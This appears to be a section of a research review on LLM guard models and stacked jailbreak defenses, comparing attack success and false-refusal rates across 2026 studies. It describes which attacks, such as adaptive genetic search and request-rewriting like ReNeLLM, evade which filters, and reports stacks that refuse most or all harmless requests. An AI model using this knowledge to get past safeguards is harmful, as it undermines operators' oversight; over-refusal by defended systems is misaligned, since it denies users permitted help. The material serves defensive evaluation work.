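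Some guards read a written policy along with the text, so in principle an operator could switch policies without retraining the guard. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that each unsafe example violated, which made the example acceptable. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guard, changed its verdict to safe in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar problem in image guards, which often recognized risky content but didn't consistently change their verdict when the policy changed.

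Bei and colleagues had more success with their own guard, PolicyMem, which stores a separate representation of each policy. Given only written descriptions of the Aegis 2.0 policies, it reached 92% of the detection score it had after training on labeled Aegis examples. It was much worse at identifying which policy a text violated until it had about 50 examples for each policy.

### Defenses against catastrophic misuse

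Some defenses are designed to cover only a few harms. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, mainly target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results provide no evidence about fraud or self-harm. Failing to block those harms wouldn't contradict Anthropic's claims. Similarly, Maple and colleagues note that FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out non-violent crime, hate and self-harm, all of which a general-purpose chatbot will encounter.

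Some evidence suggests that guards resist attacks better on severe harms. *Poly-Guard* (2025) attacked five guards with added strings of text and found that the attacks succeeded less often in high-severity categories. The test included only examples that all five guards had flagged before the attack, so disagreement about policy can't explain the difference. But overall protection was poor, and more than 90% of attacks got past one version of Granite Guardian.

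An operator that needs wider coverage could combine several narrow guards. Mo and colleagues' RouteGuard sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist guards, on topics such as cybersecurity and physical harm. On the two held-out datasets, its largest version detected harm about as well as a single fine-tuned Llama Guard (an F1 of 66.3 versus 66.1) and was better at naming the type of harm (a score of 53.0 versus 46.4).

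### Languages other than English

A guard that supports many languages may have learned much more about harm in some than in others. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up about 95% of its training data, and Chinese and English alone make up nearly half. Its developers used another model to translate existing examples into 15 languages. Translated examples can help a guard recognize the same request in Thai, but they don't add scams or insults that exist only in Thailand.

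The classifier that judges the answers may have the same weakness as the guard. *SalamahBench* (2026) evaluates Arabic models by dialect and harm category, and one of its classifiers is Qwen3Guard 8B, whose training data is less than 5% Arabic. If the classifier misses harmful answers in one dialect, a model will appear safer in that dialect than it is. Native speakers would have to check answers in each dialect to rule this out.

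### What a fair test must hold constant

To find out whether protection extends to new harms, researchers should change only the harms. The target model, attacks, number of attempts, judge and blocking threshold should stay the same, and the requests should have similar wording and length. Each category also needs its own undefended ASR and its own harmless requests. Without harmless requests about drugs, for example, a guard that blocks every question about drugs would look excellent in that category.

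When the two lists follow different policies, evaluators should label every request under both. They can then check whether the guard misses harm on the requests that both policies forbid, and use the requests that only one forbids to see how much the policies disagree. A single score for both groups would mix the guard's misses with the policies' disagreement.

Each category also needs enough requests. JailbreakBench has ten per category. If a defense stops all ten, the 95% interval for the true ASR extends to 28%. If it stopped all 24 requests that MLCommons uses for each hazard, tried once each on one model, the interval would extend to 14%.

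## Do several defenses together hold up better than one?

Stacking defenses helps when each one catches attacks that the others miss. It works well against fixed collections of attacks. In one 2026 study, three recommended stacks cut attack success on two newer models by 85% to 100%. Stacking works much less well when the attacker adapts. In another 2026 study, an adaptive attack succeeded 2% of the time against seven defenses together and 3% against the best of them alone. The seven together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the best one.

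### How failures combine

An attack on a stack has to get past every defense in it. Suppose two defenses read the same prompts and let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the attacks. The share that gets past both is

$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each defense misses 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and only 4% of attacks get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the share is $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16$, or 12%. Adding the second defense still helps, but it stops only half as many additional attacks as it would if the failures were independent. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the correlation is 1 and the second defense adds nothing.

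*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such correlations for checks on the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that a check should block, such as deleting a production database. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action in only 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, slightly more than either judge. Yet only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, about what independence predicts.

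Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since a DeepSeek model's misses were also correlated with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges. The rules probably complemented the judges because the two methods work so differently, though seven joint misses are too few to prove that their misses are independent. The rules also missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other subjects they weren't written for. Yang didn't test jailbreaks or attackers who adapt, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

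### Three questions about failing together

For jailbreaks, "failing together" can mean several things. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerable behaviors.** The attacker optimizes a different prompt against each defense. Do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- **Failure on the same prompt.** Both defenses read one prompt. Do they both let it through?
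- **Success against the assembled system.** The attacker optimizes prompts against the whole stack. How often does this work?

Suppose an attacker wants malware. One prompt gets past a perplexity filter because it is fluent, and another gets past a guard model because it seems innocent. Both defenses fail on the same behavior, but each might block the prompt that got past the other. The formula for joint failure applies only when both defenses receive the same prompt. Even then, it doesn't predict an attacker's success against the combined system, because the attacker can search for prompts that get past every defense at once. Some defenses also change the prompt, so the next defense receives a different one.

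The researchers measured all three quantities for the seven safeguards described earlier, mainly on the 2023 model Vicuna-7B.

### The best safeguard depends on the attack

They first tested each safeguard alone. The table shows the share of prompts each one blocked for three classes of attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) under two adaptive attacks. The first adaptive attack is a genetic search that combines fluent framing sentences around the request. The second uses a language model to rewrite the attack prompt based on the target's replies.

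| Safeguard on Vicuna | Plain requests blocked | Fixed suffix blocked | Genetic-search prompts blocked | ASR, genetic search | ASR, rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 74% | 22% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 24% |
| Probe, early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 21% |
| Probe, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% | 73% | 21% |
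| Safety prompt | – | – | – | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation method | – | – | – | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% | 3% | 19% |

The perplexity filter blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix and none of the fluent ones. The guard model cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but the rewriting attack still succeeded against it 19% of the time. The rewriting attack tried only about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. However, it can rewrite the harmful request into one that the guard classifies as harmless, while the genetic search leaves the request intact.

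The guard had no clear effect on the rewriting attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attacks failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The safety prompt showed the opposite pattern, doing nothing against the genetic search but cutting the rewriting attack's success rate by about two thirds. An operator who tested only one of these attacks would have kept the wrong safeguard for the other.

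The best argument for stacking is that an operator doesn't know which attack will come next, and a stack with both the guard and the safety prompt might protect against either one. The paper reports no test of the rewriting attack on the assembled stack, so it isn't clear how much of this benefit would remain under that attack.

### Shared blind spots or easy requests?

Leaving out the guard, the results don't show that any two safeguards share a weakness of their own. Under the genetic search, the correlation between the failures of any two was between 0.49 and 0.65, but two runs of the attack on undefended Vicuna already had a correlation of 0.62. No pair was clearly above that level.

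The defenses tended to fail on the same requests mostly because some requests succeed more easily than others. If Vicuna readily answers 70 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 30, two defenses that block nothing will both fail on the same 70. In a statistical model, the requested behavior accounted for 69% of the variation in attack outcomes. After the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded without a defense, the average correlation between defenses fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

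These shares vary with the model and the attack. The requested behavior accounted for 50% of the variation on Llama-2-7b-chat and 39% under the rewriting attack on Vicuna. A correlation between two defenses measured on one model with one attack is therefore a poor guide to how they would work together on other models or against other attacks.

The correlation between safeguards' failures on the same prompts can also mislead about whether they share a weakness. Of 800 prompts from the different searches, the perplexity filter and the early-layer probe each blocked none, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard blocked 786. The failures of the perplexity filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 only because neither blocked anything.

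A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts (64%), but attack outcomes barely changed because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. Scoring the undefended model on the same prompts is the only way to notice this.

### Attacking the whole stack

The genetic search succeeded 2.3% of the time against all seven safeguards on Vicuna, compared with 3.0% against the guard alone. Because so few attacks got past the guard, this comparison can't show whether the other six safeguards helped. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked those six as a separate stack.

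When all six defenses were stacked, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% for the best single defense, the perturbation method. An operator who hadn't attacked the stack might have estimated its attack success rate from separate tests of each defense, in which all six failed on 47% of requests. That estimate implies an 18-point improvement over the best single defense, but the actual improvement was 8 points. None of the four pairs of defenses tested had a lower attack success rate than the better defense in the pair alone.

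The paper attributes the gap between the estimate and the result to interactions among the defenses, but much of it may come from randomness in the attack. As calculated earlier, about 7 of every 100 requests succeed in one run against undefended Vicuna but fail in the next. An operator who tested two useless filters separately would therefore expect the pair to lower the ASR by about 7 points. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points, so randomness could explain most of each gap. Either way, adding up the results of separate tests overstates how much protection the combined defenses provide.

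Interactions are a much better explanation for the false refusals. When each of the seven safeguards ran alone, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless requests. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. This gap was the same in all three runs, and these tests involved no random search for attacks. The safety prompt and the perturbation method both change what the model reads, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone. On 400 harmless OR-Bench requests, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, and the stack refused 99.5%. Undefended Vicuna refused 8% of the first 100 requests and 16% of the OR-Bench requests.

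On Llama 2, the seven-member stack stopped all 300 attacks, while 15% succeeded with no defense. But the stack also refused all 500 harmless requests, so blocking every attack isn't evidence of useful protection. Without the guard, 6.3% of attacks succeeded against the stack, which is no better than the 5.3% with the safety prompt alone.

### Fifteen defenses at three stages

The most favorable evidence for stacking defenses comes from CASCADE, a framework that Luo and Han published in September 2026. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defenses. The defenses filter the prompt, change it, or filter the answer, and operators can add them without access to the model's weights.

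Luo and Han first ran the attacks on six undefended models and chose five that worked well and represented different types. They then discarded defenses and combinations that reduced answer quality too much, and tested the rest against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They allowed each attack 5 to 80 attempts per request, and counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the percentage reduction in ASR, averaged over the attacks and both models. Answer quality is based on how often a language-model judge preferred three other models' answers to a reference model's.

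| Stage | Defense | Reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Perplexity filter | 19.2% | –8.9% |
| Prompt filter | Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | –0.8% |
| Prompt filter | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 70.1% | –6.7% |
| Prompt filter | WildGuard | 79.9% | –9.6% |
| Prompt filter | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | –9.6% |
| Prompt filter | All four of these filters | 95.4% | –11.5% |
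| Prompt change | Examples of refusals | 12.1% | –1.5% |
| Prompt change | SelfReminder | 18.1% | –6.7% |
| Prompt change | Examples and SelfReminder | 30.5% | –13.9% |
| Answer filter | Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | –4.1% |
| Answer filter | WildGuard | 70.8% | –6.8% |
| Answer filter | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | –7.4% |
| Answer filter | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 86.7% | –8.9% |
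| Answer filter | Those three and XGuard | 87.6% | –9.1% |

In the full results, some combinations work because each filter covers the other's main weakness. On Vicuna, a perplexity filter cut the success rate of one attack with a machine-optimized suffix from 93% to 1%, but did nothing against a second attack, which succeeded every time. Prompt Guard 2 stopped the second attack completely but let the suffix attack through 60% of the time. Together, the filters cut the suffix attack's success rate to 1% and the second attack's to 0%.

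Combining defenses helps less once the remaining attacks are hard for every filter to catch. Adding a fourth answer filter raised the average reduction by less than one point. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it in a harmless-looking task, still had an ASR of 86% on Vicuna when the perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 were used together.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defenses for operators with different priorities. They retested the combinations on two small models from a newer generation, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 requests from HarmBench instead of the original 100 from JailbreakBench. 13.5% of the new requests overlapped with the old ones.

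| Priority | Combination | Reduction, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | Reduction, GPT-5.4 mini | Reduction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard; SelfReminder; Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.2 s |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard; Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 35.1 billion | 0.5 s |
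| Low memory | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, on prompts only | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 7.1 billion | None |

This is good evidence that the combinations also work on new models and requests, but weaker evidence that they work against new attacks, because the same five attacks were used to choose the combinations and to test them on the newer models.

The averages also give every attack equal weight, regardless of how often it succeeds without a defense. On GPT-5.4 mini, stopping the suffix attack, which succeeded only 2% of the time without a defense, counted as much as stopping one that succeeded 74% of the time. A high average can hide an attack that still often succeeds. The low-memory combination reduced attack success on Gemini by 84.8% on average, but ReNeLLM still succeeded on 57% of requests, down from 92%. With the security combination, ReNeLLM never succeeded, and the most successful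 remaining attack succeeded 16.5% of the time.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ mainly in what the attacker knew. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defenses. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed optimized their attacks against the safeguards.

The second study's results show how much the choice of attack matters. With a fixed suffix, the ASR on undefended Vicuna was 32%. The perplexity filter cut it to 0%, the perturbation method to 5% and the safety prompt to 13%. From these results alone, most operators would have concluded that all three were worth combining. Against the adaptive genetic search, the ASRs for the same three defenses were 65% to 75%.

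The stacks also contained different kinds of defenses. CASCADE's recommended combinations contain two to five guard models, while six of the seven safeguards in the other study used simpler methods. A stack of several guards might resist an adaptive attacker better than one guard and six weak safeguards. But both studies found that guards have trouble with rewritten requests. In CASCADE, using WildGuard to filter Vicuna's prompts held two attacks to success rates of 2% and 3% and stopped a third completely, but ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests, still succeeded on 60% of them. If several guards struggle with the same kind of rewriting, adding more of them will help less than one would expect from their separate scores.

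An attacker can also target the stack as a whole. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier pipeline around Qwen3-14B that cut the success rate of standard attacks to 0%. An attack designed for layered defenses succeeded against it on 71% of requests for help with catastrophic misuse. Given this result and Nasr and colleagues' success against individual filters, CASCADE's reductions might not hold against an attacker who studied the combination.

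### Getting more protection for the same number of refusals

The most dependable benefit of stacking defenses is wider coverage of known attacks. A perplexity filter for gibberish and a guard for common jailbreak phrasing can be worth combining even if a skilled attacker can beat both. In most of CASCADE's stacks, any one filter can block a request. Adding a filter to such a stack can't reduce the number of prompts it blocks, whether harmful or harmless, so false alarms add up, as they did for erase-and-check.

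Without a defense, the newer models refused none of the 250 safe XSTest questions, but with either of CASCADE's two larger combinations they refused 7% to 8%. With the low-memory combination they refused only 1.2%, but answer quality on everyday instructions fell by 6% on GPT-5.4 mini and 10% on Gemini. Because this combination's filters only pass or block prompts, most of that loss probably came from blocking ordinary instructions. XSTest alone would not have shown this loss. The security combination slightly improved GPT-5.4 mini's measured answer quality, perhaps because SelfReminder led to clearer answers, so a safety prompt can raise or lower quality.

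A system can combine the defenses' scores instead of letting each defense block a prompt on its own. It can then allow a prompt that one defense rates slightly suspicious and another rates very likely harmless. The operator can set a single threshold on the combined score to keep the false-refusal rate fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this approach while developing Anthropic's newer classifiers. They used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak earlier systems, and set every classifier and combination to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Averaging the scores of a probe and a small external classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more than pairing the small classifier with a second external one, even though that pair required more computing power. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than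 the second external classifier's were. All of them were trained on similar data, so the lower correlation must come largely from the probe reading the target model's activations while the external classifiers read the text.

This is a fairer test than most comparisons of stacked defenses, because the combination couldn't score better just by refusing more requests. The researchers chose the weighting on the test data, which favors the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair. The attacks were fixed, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the combination resists attackers who adapt. The later human tests of the complete system, described above, are better evidence on that point.

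The two-stage arrangement described earlier can stop more attacks than running the external classifier on everything, with about a hundredth of the computation. It works only for operators with access to the model's activations. Someone who builds a service on a closed model has to rely on text classifiers, whose errors are more likely to overlap.

Improving one defense doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added rules about cloud services to the text-matching filter, which lowered the filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. Yet the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three AI judges had let through, because the judges already recognized the actions the rules were written to catch.
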